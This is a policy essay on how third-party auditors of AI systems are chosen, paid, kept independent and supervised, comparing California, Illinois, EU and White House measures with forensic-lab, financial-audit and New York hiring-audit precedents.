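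Of the two states, only Illinois requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 expressly creates no duty to hire an IVO, and AB 1405 controls who may perform certain audits without requiring anyone to commission one. AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", which checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It therefore probably wouldn't cover the hospital's test of how many tumours the scan software misses, but it probably would cover an audit of a frontier developer's safety framework, because California already requires large frontier developers to write and follow these frameworks.

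The EU code asks its signatories to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic in a field with so few assessors, but it also gives developers some reason not to search hard.

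AB 1405 would do little to test an auditor's competence. An applicant sends the state its contact details, any certificates it holds, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must explain the basis for any claim that the auditor's methods are accurate. AB 1405 sensibly requires the people on each audit to have the necessary knowledge and skills together, but they don't have to prove it to anyone before they start.

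From 2029, auditors must clearly display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but only on its own website. A hospital that sees "California registered AI auditor" in a brochure could easily mistake it for a credential, when it would be about as informative as a business licence.

Designation as an IVO under SB 813 could be worth more. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and the tests they plan to use, and the agency can reject them. This resembles accreditation, but its value will depend on criteria that the agency has until January 2028 to write. Nothing in the bill would stop the agency from making applicants search for planted faults, which would be better than relying on CVs. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing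 AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, but their employers have a stake in which criteria the agency chooses.

### Ties that disqualify an auditor

Illinois bars an auditor from having any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and from charging contingent fees. An auditor therefore cannot hold the developer's shares or earn a bonus for a favourable report. These rules are clear, and a regulator can use documents to check compliance. But a friendship or the hope of future work is not obviously a financial interest.

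AB 1405 is broader. It bars an auditor from taking on a covered audit if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. The phrase "other interest or relationship" could cover a marriage, such as the one between a METR investigator and a future board member of OpenAI's foundation, but nobody will know exactly what it covers until the agency or a court applies it. AB 1405 also does not expressly ban contingent fees. The general clause probably covers them, because it exempts only "reasonable compensation" for doing the audit, but the legislature could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence.

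The EU code's definition of an independent evaluator rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. SB 813 uses very similar language but leaves out "financial". Instead, it requires the agency to consider whether an IVO ensures that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. It is hard to see how an assessor that gets 60 percent of its income from one developer could count as independent under the code. In California, the agency would have to decide whether the money had influenced the assessor's judgement, which is much harder to establish than the size of a payment.

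Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from accepting employment with a company within 12 months of completing its audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor during the previous 12 months.

The final text drops the first bar. People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company while they take part in it, but they can apply the day after they finish. An auditor who plans to do so has a reason to be lenient during the audit, even if no negotiation takes place. A year's ban would also have had a drawback, because only a few employers hire people with these skills, and some people would refuse to work as auditors if it kept them from joining the other employers for a year.

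The second bar still applies, but more narrowly. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or took a material part in it. A developer's former head of safety testing would have to wait a year before auditing those tests, but a former salesperson could join the team at once. This is a reasonable way to let experienced people into the field, although it would not stop someone from auditing close friends in a department where they never worked.

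Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or senior finance officer worked for the firm and took part in auditing the company within the year before the audit began. The individual can take the job, but the company then has to find another auditor. Legislators who think it too harsh to ban AI auditors from taking such jobs could copy this rule.

### The exemption for accountants

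AB 1405 treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence rules if they comply with California's accountancy law and with the code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They still have to register.

There is a fair argument against making accountants follow a second set of independence rules. They already face detailed rules on independence, and a state board can discipline them. A second set would add cost and might conflict with the first.

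But AB 1405 flatly bans many conflicts that the professional standards let accountants handle by weighing how serious the threat is and adding safeguards. An accounting firm can sometimes advise a client and later audit the result, provided the client's managers made the decisions and accepted responsibility for them. A large accounting firm might therefore be free to take an audit that AB 1405 would forbid to a five-person research group with the same history. The exemption also changes who enforces the rules. If the agency finds that an accounting firm in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the firm and the Board of Accountancy, which then investigates under its own procedures.

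### Publication, penalties and the value of a pass

AB 1405 requires an auditor to give the audited company a report that covers the scope, the results, the evidence and any faults, as well as anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. These are good requirements, and would have forced METR to disclose most of the limits it reported voluntarily in its work on OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the auditor owes the report only to the company, and the law does not require the company to show it to customers.

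IVOs will report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on particular AI systems. SB 315 does have publication requirements for audit results, but it also exempts some information from Illinois's freedom of information law, so outsiders will probably not see everything that officials see. Under the DSA's sensible compromise, a platform can remove confidential material from the public version of an audit report but must send regulators the full report and explain the removals.

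In California, the penalties apply to the auditor. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own. Illinois provides for civil penalties but does not let members of the public sue under the act.

SB 813 once rewarded developers for a good assessment with strong legal protection. In an early version, a developer could have used a product's certificate as a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it.

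This change was important because the more a certificate is worth, the more a developer gains from finding a lenient assessor. Suppose a developer faces a $100 million claim, and a certificate would cut its chance of losing from 50 percent to 30 percent. The certificate would be worth $20 million to the developer, far more than any likely fee, so the developer would search hard for somebody willing to issue it. The final wording makes a certificate less valuable, which weakens that incentive but also gives developers less reason to volunteer for an assessment.

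### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which appears under SpaceX in the later deadlines.

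*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four parts of the two-page accord. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess them too. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

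This is a decent outline of how a company might supervise itself, and it resembles the way large companies organise financial controls. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord leaves open turning its measures into law later.

It also does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from rules that require accreditation, but her description of the gap is accurate. She also wants any standards to be affordable for smaller developers, which is a reasonable concern given how few organisations can do the work.

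In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have its board committee meet. As Stan notes, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

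A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will check. The company might ask the auditor to help write them in January, since the auditor is an obvious choice. If it did, the auditor would be assessing its own advice by February. A company can avoid this by banning advisory work in the auditor's contract.

The embedded METR team that Anthropic announced in October may already satisfy the accord, which accepts an "auditor or evaluator". It less clearly satisfies the December pledge to hire an external auditor, because METR takes no payment from AI companies and has mostly examined risks and models, not company controls. Without a definition, Anthropic can decide for itself whether METR is enough.

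### A firm that bids to audit its own advice

This invented case is set in 2029, when both states' laws will be in force. A consulting firm helped a large frontier developer write its safety framework and finished on 30 June 2028. The firm now offers to audit whether the developer followed the framework during 2028, for a fixed fee of $1 million. The audit would start on 1 May 2029. The developer has paid the firm in full for the earlier work. The firm owns no shares in the developer, and nobody on its team has ever worked there.

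AB 1405 would probably bar the firm from doing the audit. An auditor may not perform a covered audit that requires it to evaluate its own work, including anything it "materially designed" for the audited company. The firm would have a weak argument if it said it would judge only whether the developer followed the framework, not the framework's quality. The auditor has to describe the faults it finds, and some of them may come from passages that the firm wrote vaguely or left out. A firm that had only corrected the framework's spelling would have a better case. The ban has no time limit, so the firm could not become eligible by waiting. The result might be different for an accounting firm that met the AICPA's standards.

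**SB 813** does not settle whether the firm may do the audit. The firm passes the part of the independence test that covers operations and management, because it does not depend on the developer for either. The agency will have to decide how an IVO should manage a conflict like this, and could forbid the audit or accept a safeguard such as a separate team. Whatever it decides, the developer can hire a firm that is not an IVO.

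The two financial rules in **SB 315** do not exclude the firm, since it has no interest beyond its fee and the fee is fixed. Whether the firm qualifies then depends on how Illinois officials interpret the requirement that the audit be independent. The act directs the state's emergency management agency to issue guidance, and it would be useful for the agency to answer this question before 2028.

**The White House accord** allows the developer to hire the firm and call it independent. Desai uses almost the same example and thinks such a firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny", but the accord doesn't assign anyone to scrutinise it.

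**The EU code** covers outside tests of models, so it would not govern an audit of the framework. If the firm bid to test the developer's model, its finances would matter. For a firm with $20 million in annual income, a past contract worth $300,000 would hardly create dependence on the developer, but one worth $6 million might.

Article 37 of the DSA covers online platforms, but its rule is easy to apply here. An auditor must not have provided related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit. The firm finished its consulting only ten months before the start of this audit, so it would have to wait until July. It would also have to promise not to sell related advice to the developer for a year after the audit.

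Sarbanes-Oxley concerns financial audits, and its list of banned services includes designing a client's financial information systems. The SEC applies the ban to both the period the audit covers and the period when the auditor is working. By analogy, the firm could not audit the developer for 2028, because it was still advising the developer in the first half of that year. It might be able to audit the developer for 2029.

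The European and American time limits reduce financial influence fairly well, because a consulting relationship that ended a year ago has less influence than one that might resume next week. They do much less about self-review. Even an honest firm that missed an important risk when it wrote the framework will probably miss it again, whether it waits ten months or thirteen. AB 1405's ban has no time limit, so it addresses self-review better.

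In such a small field, however, a permanent ban could exclude many qualified auditors, because the people who understand safety frameworks have often helped to write them. When Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, it thanked ARC Evals (now METR) for its expertise. Anthropic has since revised the framework, so METR's early advice probably doesn't amount to having "materially designed" the current version. But a strict reading could still bar METR from auditing a framework it understands unusually well. One solution is for METR to test the models and for another body to audit the framework.

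The hospital can adopt AB 1405's rule by stating in its own agreement that the assessor has not designed, built or operated any part of the scan software, its controls or its validation study. If a firm can't sign that, the hospital should hire it to explain the product and find someone else to assess it.

### Why developers still choose and pay

Illinois, SB 813, the DSA and the rules for financial auditors all let the assessed company pay the assessor but forbid contingent fees. The company also normally chooses the assessor, although in financial auditing a committee of its board does this.

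A ban on contingent fees is easy to defend. Hardly anybody would trust an auditor who earned an extra $500,000 for a favourable report, and a regulator can detect a written bonus by reading the contract. There are also respectable arguments for letting the company pay. Assessors need an income, taxpayers may not want to provide it, and AB 1405 explicitly states that reasonable pay does not by itself make an auditor biased. A developer that chooses its own assessor can also find one with the right skills and security. Financial auditing offers a precedent, since companies have paid their auditors for generations. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, so this model will probably have a lot of influence in California.

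The main objection is that the ban covers payment for an assessor's current report but not for later ones. Under the ban, the assessor in the earlier example would still stand to lose $5 million in future fees by being honest, and Gujarat's factory auditors would still have faced similar pressure.

SB 813's reference to "reasonable market rates" may not help much either. It should stop a developer from buying goodwill with an inflated fee, but where clients choose their auditors, the market rate can fall below the cost of doing the work properly, as it did in Gujarat. California's agency could ask each IVO to show that its fee covers the hours and tests in its plan. Neither California law limits the share of an assessor's income that can come from one developer. The agency could add a limit, since SB 813 lets it write detailed criteria and AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards.

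Companies also pay their own financial auditors, and investors still mostly rely on the resulting accounts. Defenders of developer-pays could cite this, but financial auditors work under restrictions that the new AI rules mostly lack. Sarbanes-Oxley makes an audit committee of independent directors responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, so that managers don't choose who examines their figures. The act also created a federal body to inspect audit firms.

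The six signatories could copy the first of these protections without any new law. The accord already calls for an independent board committee to receive the external auditor's reports. A company could let that committee choose the auditor, set the fee and decide whether to dismiss the auditor. This would be weaker than having a regulator assign the auditor, because the directors would still work for the company. But it would take these decisions away from the people who want to release the next model on time. The committee could also give the auditor a single fixed term and bar it from consulting work.

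## Supervising the assessors

A board committee may choose its auditor carefully and still be unable to tell whether the auditor did the work properly. The hospital has the same problem when the scan vendor shows it a certificate. A more expert body could check the certifier, but that body can also make mistakes, depend on fees, or accept what it is told without checking.

### The chain behind a certificate

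Normally a certification body audits the developer, and an accreditation body audits the certification body by reading its procedures and staff records and watching some of its audits. Accreditation bodies must themselves follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, to keep their international recognition. Since January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has brought this work together internationally, according to TRECCERT, a company that certifies individuals.

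American, British and Dutch bodies have accredited BSI, a large certifier, to certify how companies manage AI (BSI, 2026). If BSI certified the scan vendor, the hospital would rely on BSI's audit of the vendor and on those three bodies' checks of BSI.

In Canada, MHM Advisory was the first certifier to get this kind of accreditation. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that Jose Costa, one of the firm's principals, warned about cheap certificates from unaccredited competitors. Costa has a commercial interest in winning those competitors' customers, but he is right that no outside body has checked an unaccredited certifier's competence or impartiality.

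Developers pay certifiers, and certifiers in turn pay the bodies that accredit them. The American accreditation body, ANAB, for example, lists its AI programme in a fee schedule (ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)*). The conflict of interest remains at this higher level, though it is probably weaker because an accreditation body with many clients depends less on any one of them.

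An accreditation body that watches only a few audits can also miss the bad ones. Suppose a certifier carries out 100 audits a year and does 10 of them badly. If the accreditation body watches two at random, it has a 19 percent chance of picking a bad one, and the auditors will probably take more care while being watched. If a second team instead repeats part of 20 audits, chosen at random after the first team has finished, the chance of picking at least one bad audit is about 90 percent.

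### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certificates it governs

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, applies to the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It adds AI-specific rules to an older standard for certifiers of management systems in general.

The final draft from ISO has fairly strict rules on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not sell its certification clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. It must have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers harm from failings in the certification, not product liability for the AI itself.

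The draft treats competence as a property of the whole audit team, much as Brundage and colleagues do. The certifier has to consider both the type of AI and its use, so a team auditing the scan vendor would need to know something about image recognition and healthcare. But the certifier itself decides how much knowledge each role requires, and the accreditation body then has to judge whether that is enough.

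The draft bases the length of an audit partly on the number of people who work on the client's AI. Headcount makes sense for an audit of procedures, since more staff means more interviews, but it is a poor guide to danger, because five people can write software that reads a million scans. The draft allows adjustments to the basic figure, and a good certifier would make one in such a case.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that an organisation has policies, responsibilities and risk controls for its AI and keeps them under review. It doesn't show how often a model makes mistakes. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that a certificate can cover a single department, and that a new company may be able to get one before it is fully operating. The consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully deals with changes in a model's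 performance after retraining. A vendor of tumour-detection software could therefore follow its certified update procedure and still release a version that misses more tumours than the previous one.

Sartoretto calls the standard "intentionally general". After a pilot, the Standards Council of Canada concluded that riskier uses also need schemes for particular sectors, with criteria that an auditor can test. For scan software, such a scheme might set the maximum share of tumours a product may miss and the number of scans an auditor must check. Without such a scheme, the certificate mainly indicates that the vendor is organised.

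The hospital should look up the certifier on the accreditation body's website, as UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* invites people to do for Britain, and then read the scope on the certificate. A certificate that covers only the vendor's customer-service chatbot is irrelevant to the scans.

### The Washington laboratory

Accreditation has a much longer record in forensic science, and the crime laboratory in Washington, DC, is a good test of it because almost every recommended safeguard was in place. In 2009 the National Academies' report on forensic science called for laboratories to be independent of the police. Partly in response, Washington passed a law in 2011 that removed its laboratory from the police department, required accreditation, and set up a Science Advisory Board of outside experts.

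Washington, D.C.'s new Department of Forensic Sciences opened in October 2012. The next month, a consulting firm reported in a letter that only two of eleven fingerprint examiners had passed its skills test. SNA International's *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report* (2021), a review the city commissioned, found no evidence that the laboratory had acted on the result or kept a copy of the letter, which SNA got from the consulting firm.

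In 2014 prosecutors questioned the laboratory's interpretation of DNA mixtures. Outside experts found a systemic problem, and the DNA unit stopped casework for ten months in 2015. The laboratory looked for the causes only in that unit. SNA thinks a broader investigation might have exposed the weaknesses in other units years earlier.

The crisis came from a murder case in which the laboratory's firearms examiners concluded that one gun had fired cartridge cases found at two scenes. Examiners hired by the federal prosecutors concluded that there were two guns. Five of the laboratory's examiners eventually favoured one gun, while two favoured two guns. Managers settled on "inconclusive", which SNA considers improper because the marks were clear enough to rule out a single gun. According to *Statement of Karl A. Racine, Attorney General for the District of Columbia* (2021), managers also concealed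 tests that supported the defendant, and prosecutors learned of them only after a judge ordered the laboratory to hand over documents.

The accreditation body, ANAB, had a chance to catch this when a federal prosecutor sent it a complaint about the case in June 2020. In July, ANAB's assessors spent five days on the firearms unit, with specific instructions to look into the complaint, which the laboratory did not know about. They found a few faults, which the laboratory corrected. ANAB continued the accreditation on 1 October and closed the complaint the next day, according to the D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *Science Advisory Board WebEx Meeting Minutes* (2021).

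Prosecutors and Racine's office then got a report from three outside experts, who had no confidence in the unit's results. Two weeks later, on 2 April 2021, ANAB suspended the whole laboratory. *Immediate Suspension of the Department of Forensic Sciences' ANAB Accreditation* (Sale, 2021) cited credible evidence that the laboratory had deliberately concealed information from ANAB's assessors. ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditation body to begin withdrawal in such a case. The withdrawal took effect on 2 May, seven months after ANAB had renewed its approval.

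SNA later found 33 areas in which the laboratory fell short of accreditation requirements or related standards. Ten were in the digital evidence unit, whose procedures were not based on validated methods. But it also found that the laboratory's documents made it appear compliant. Racine told the city council that accreditation "is not designed to" uncover misconduct of this kind. That is a fair defence of ANAB, but also a good reason not to treat accreditation as proof that the results are right.

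The advisory board did no better. It asked several times for case files, but the laboratory refused and gave it summaries. Its meetings were mostly slideshows about the laboratory's achievements, and one person told SNA that the board was a "paper tiger". An expert board for an AI assessor could fail in the same way if it had no right to see the underlying evidence.

The people who exposed the laboratory had ties of their own. DCist reports that the city's appeal described one of the outside experts as a "disappointed applicant" for the director's job and claimed that he was a friend of a lawyer in the prosecutors' office. SNA discloses that it had won a contract to improve the laboratory's computer system, and its report recommends further improvements to it. These ties deserve attention, but SNA examined the murder case before it met the three experts and came to the same conclusion as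 they had. The finding also helped the defendant, which one would not expect prosecutors to want.

Independence from the police removed one source of pressure, but managers still had a reputation to protect. AI assessors will also want to protect their reputations, even if no developer pays them.

The biology and chemistry units regained accreditation in late 2023 and the fingerprint unit in January 2025, according to WTOP's *Another unit of DC’s long-troubled crime lab has been cleared to work* (2025). The laboratory later disclosed two open investigations of its crime scene unit in its answers to the D.C. Council's *J&PS Performance Oversight Questions (FY2025-26)* (2026). It was alleged in anonymous complaints that staff had invented arrival times to meet a performance target and inflated the number of scenes they attended.

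### A regulator that can stop the work

England and Wales have gone further than accreditation by also regulating forensic science in law. The government created the post of Forensic Science Regulator in 2007, but the regulator had to rely mainly on persuasion until Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021. A statutory code took effect in October 2023 and requires accreditation for many kinds of forensic work.

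The regulator can investigate anyone whose forensic work may create a substantial risk of harming an investigation or the course of justice, and can demand documents. It can then issue a compliance notice ordering the provider to fix the problem, and can forbid the work until the provider does. The provider can appeal to a tribunal. Courts may take a breach of the code into account when they consider evidence, though a breach is not itself an offence.

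These powers would have helped in Washington, where the laboratory refused to let the three experts in. An accreditation body can punish a refusal only by withdrawing its approval, and it has no power over a provider that never sought approval. A regulator with similar powers over AI assessors could demand the evidence behind a doubtful certificate and stop a firm from doing medical assessments while letting it continue its other work. No published study seems to have measured yet whether the English powers have reduced errors.

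### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything in the audit. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either. These rules are quite good at stopping auditors from reviewing their own work, but they require no proof of competence, and the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

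The main measurement is the impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If the tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 student investigators to look for audit results on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and the required notices to applicants from 13. Nobody can say how many of the rest broke the law, because it covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide that their tools do neither. Nearly all the published ratios were above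 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish them.

The city department in charge of enforcement relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement, during which the department received only two complaints about hiring tools. Rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them, so the low number is not very reassuring. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place.

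The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found 17 possible violations. This shows that supervision can be as superficial as the audits it is meant to check. New York had a decent definition of independence, but it mattered little because hardly anybody checked whether an audit had taken place.

### Auditors under inspection and under pressure

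Financial auditing has the most systematic inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, examines a sample of audits of listed companies each year. Its most serious ordinary finding is that a firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Inspectors found this in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26 percent to 20 percent.

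The figures in a badly audited set of accounts may still be right, and the PCAOB deliberately picks many audits it considers risky, so these rates do not mean that two in five companies published false accounts. But the rates are high for a profession with examinations, licences, detailed standards and more than twenty years of federal inspections. AI assessment has much less of all this, so a regulator that inspected AI assessors and found almost no faults should first suspect its own inspections.

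A dam collapse in Brazil is a much worse example of a paid assessor's mistake. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste for the company Vale failed near the town of Brumadinho, killing 270 people. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified the dam as stable a few months earlier.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had doubts about the dam. They calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for a sudden loss of strength in the waste, below the 1.3 that experts had recommended. A safety factor is a structure's strength divided by the load on it, so 1.09 left a margin of only 9 percent. One of the engineers later told police that he had felt pressure from Vale to sign. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale had replaced another firm that would not certify the dam. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the disaster.

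The assessors apparently had the skill to measure the problem, so more training would not have addressed the pressure. Nor would a ban on contingent fees, because the assessors could still lose future work. The precedent is awkward for AI, since TÜV is the model for the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose. TÜV's reputation and long history of inspecting dangerous equipment were not enough when the client controlled the contract. An outside engineer with access to the calculation could have seen that 1.09 was below 1.3.

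### What each tool catches

| Tool | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled inspection | Missing procedures, untrained staff, poor records | Concealed work, wrong conclusions in tidy files |
| Back-checks | Wrong results, invented measurements | Faults that both teams overlook |
| Public register | False or expired claims of approval | Bad work by a listed assessor |
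| Complaint channel | Errors that customers or the public can see | Harm that nobody traces to the assessment |
| Whistleblower protection | Concealment, pressure to change a finding | Mistakes that the whole staff believes |
| Suspension | Nothing by itself, but it stops known bad work | Anything the supervisor has not already found |
| Liability for false assurance | Little in advance, but it makes carelessness expensive | Harm that is hard to prove or larger than the assessor can pay for |

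Back-checks have the best evidence behind them. They were part of the package that cut false reports in Gujarat, and re-examining the same cartridge cases exposed the Washington laboratory's errors. Because back-checks are expensive, a supervisor should concentrate them where an error would do the most harm, but also check some assessments at random so that no assessor can assume their work will go unchecked. When nobody can repeat the original assessment, proficiency tests can partly substitute for back-checks.

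The hospital can check a register in a minute, but an assessor's status changes only after somebody has discovered a problem. ANAB's entry for the Washington laboratory shows a certificate issued in October 2020 and marked "Withdrawn effective May 2, 2021" (ANAB (2020)). That notice helps only those who check after the withdrawal. California's registry of AI auditors will have the same limitation.

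Only people who can recognise a fault and have a reason to report it will complain. Washington's prosecutors could hire their own examiners, whereas New York's job applicants usually did not know there was anything to complain about. Patients whose tumours the scan software missed would be in the same position as the applicants. Hospitals should therefore collect confirmed misses and send them to whoever supervises the assessor, instead of waiting for patients to work out what happened.

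Employees can reveal things that no outsider would think to ask about. SNA describes how a firearms employee bypassed the Washington laboratory's quality system and told ANAB directly about a problem with the handling of evidence. Employees who do this risk their careers. A former employee's 2022 claim of retaliation for whistleblowing was still undecided in early 2026. An AI assessor's staff should be able to report pressure to the supervisor without going through their managers, and contracts with developers should not forbid it.

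Suspension is so disruptive that supervisors may hesitate to use it. Washington's fingerprint unit was out of action for nearly four years, and the city had to send work elsewhere while cases piled up. Suspending an AI assessor would be even harder because there are so few of them. Supervisors need milder measures too, such as a ban on new clients, compulsory back-checks or suspension in a single speciality.

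Liability works best when the assessor has money to pay damages and the claimant can show what went wrong. It could make a certifier of scan software more careful, because a hospital can count missed tumours and compare the number with the certificate's claims. But if the potential damages are too large, careful assessors may leave the field or fill their reports with disclaimers. A sensible rule would make assessors liable for carelessness or concealment, but not for missing a fault when they tested honestly.

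### Who writes the criteria

Supervisors need criteria for judging assessors, and the criteria for AI are still largely unwritten. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, proposes that a consortium of interested organisations develop some of them, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics. The consortium would also work on the skills and access to information that assessors need. The roadmap favours certifying or registering individual professionals before accrediting firms, partly because technical standards are immature. It also promises £11 million for new assurance methods.

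This is a reasonable order of work, but neither a code of ethics nor a personal certificate helps much with measuring missed tumours.

The Appia Foundation is trying to turn general standards and laws into more detailed specifications that an assessor can check, with guidance on how to check them. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts Appia, announced it in June with thirteen initial members, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Nemko Digital, a member that sells assessments, stresses that meeting the specifications is "a technical result, not a legal status".

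Appia also wants companies to reuse evidence. If a model developer has shown that its model meets a specification, a company that builds a product on the model would not have to prove it again. This could save a lot of money, but it concentrates the risk. Suppose forty vendors each need an assessment, and an assessment wrongly passes a model 5 percent of the time. If they commission separate assessments with independent errors, about two will get a wrong pass. If they all rely on the same assessment, there is a 5 percent chance that all forty have a wrong pass and a 95 percent chance that none do. Appia's members could spend some of the savings on back-checks of the evidence that most companies rely on.

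The AICPA, which is the American accountants' body, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) also have an offering in this area. AIUC wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and arranges insurance for companies that have passed an audit against it. Combining accountants with an insurer has some advantages, because accountants know how to collect and document evidence, and an insurer loses money if the audits are poor. But accountants also want to sell audits, and AIUC wants to sell policies, so neither gains from criteria so demanding that few companies can pass.

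The best argument for letting industry write criteria is that outsiders often don't know what to ask for. Developers know which tests a model can pass by memorising the answers and which faults appear only after an update. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it wants to turn lessons from building advanced models into practices that independent assessors can use. It also takes part in the international committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42006. Excluding companies like OpenAI would probably produce criteria that sound strict but measure the wrong things.

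Appia's members also have different interests. Siemens and Mastercard use other companies' AI and would suffer if it failed. Dawson (2026) writes for an insurer that needs to know how systems fail in use and how large the losses would be. In *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, he argues that no single company, government or sector should own the criteria, and that neutral governance makes the resulting evidence more credible.

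However, all thirteen initial members are companies. A group of competitors can stop any one member from writing rules in its own favour, but it is much less likely to adopt a rule that would embarrass most of them. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who write a test tend to think of what they already measure, and a company will object more loudly to a criterion it would fail than to one it would pass. The scan vendor, for example, would probably prefer a requirement to keep a log of missed tumours over a limit on how many it may miss. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

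Developers should therefore advise on the criteria without having enough votes to block them. Buyers, clinicians and representatives of the people affected could hold a majority, and the group could publish every objection and its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The group could also test the criteria before adopting them. If researchers planted serious faults in ten versions of the scan software and eight still passed, the group would know that the criteria were too weak.

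## Questioning a developer's expert in court

If the scan software misses a tumour and the patient sues, the vendor may send its chief scientist to court to defend the software. That witness probably knows the product better than anyone else there, and may also own part of the company. When American judges decide whether a jury can hear such a witness, they mainly examine the method behind the opinion. They usually leave the witness's financial interest for the jury to weigh.

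### How a federal judge decides

The Supreme Court set the modern test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Court held that a judge must check that expert evidence is relevant and reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested asking whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. None of these factors is compulsory. The Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose testimony that was admissible but weak.

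In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals at work, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. A vendor's scientist could be excluded for the same reason if she used a study of healthy lungs to defend the software's performance on scarred ones. The Court also held that appeals courts may overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite decisions about the same software and both can stand.

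*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) held that judges must check the reliability of testimony from engineers and other technical experts, not only scientists. The expert in that case had judged the cause of a tyre blowout mostly by looking at and feeling the tyre. Experts must be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary professional work, so a developer can't avoid the reliability check by saying that an opinion is based on engineering experience.

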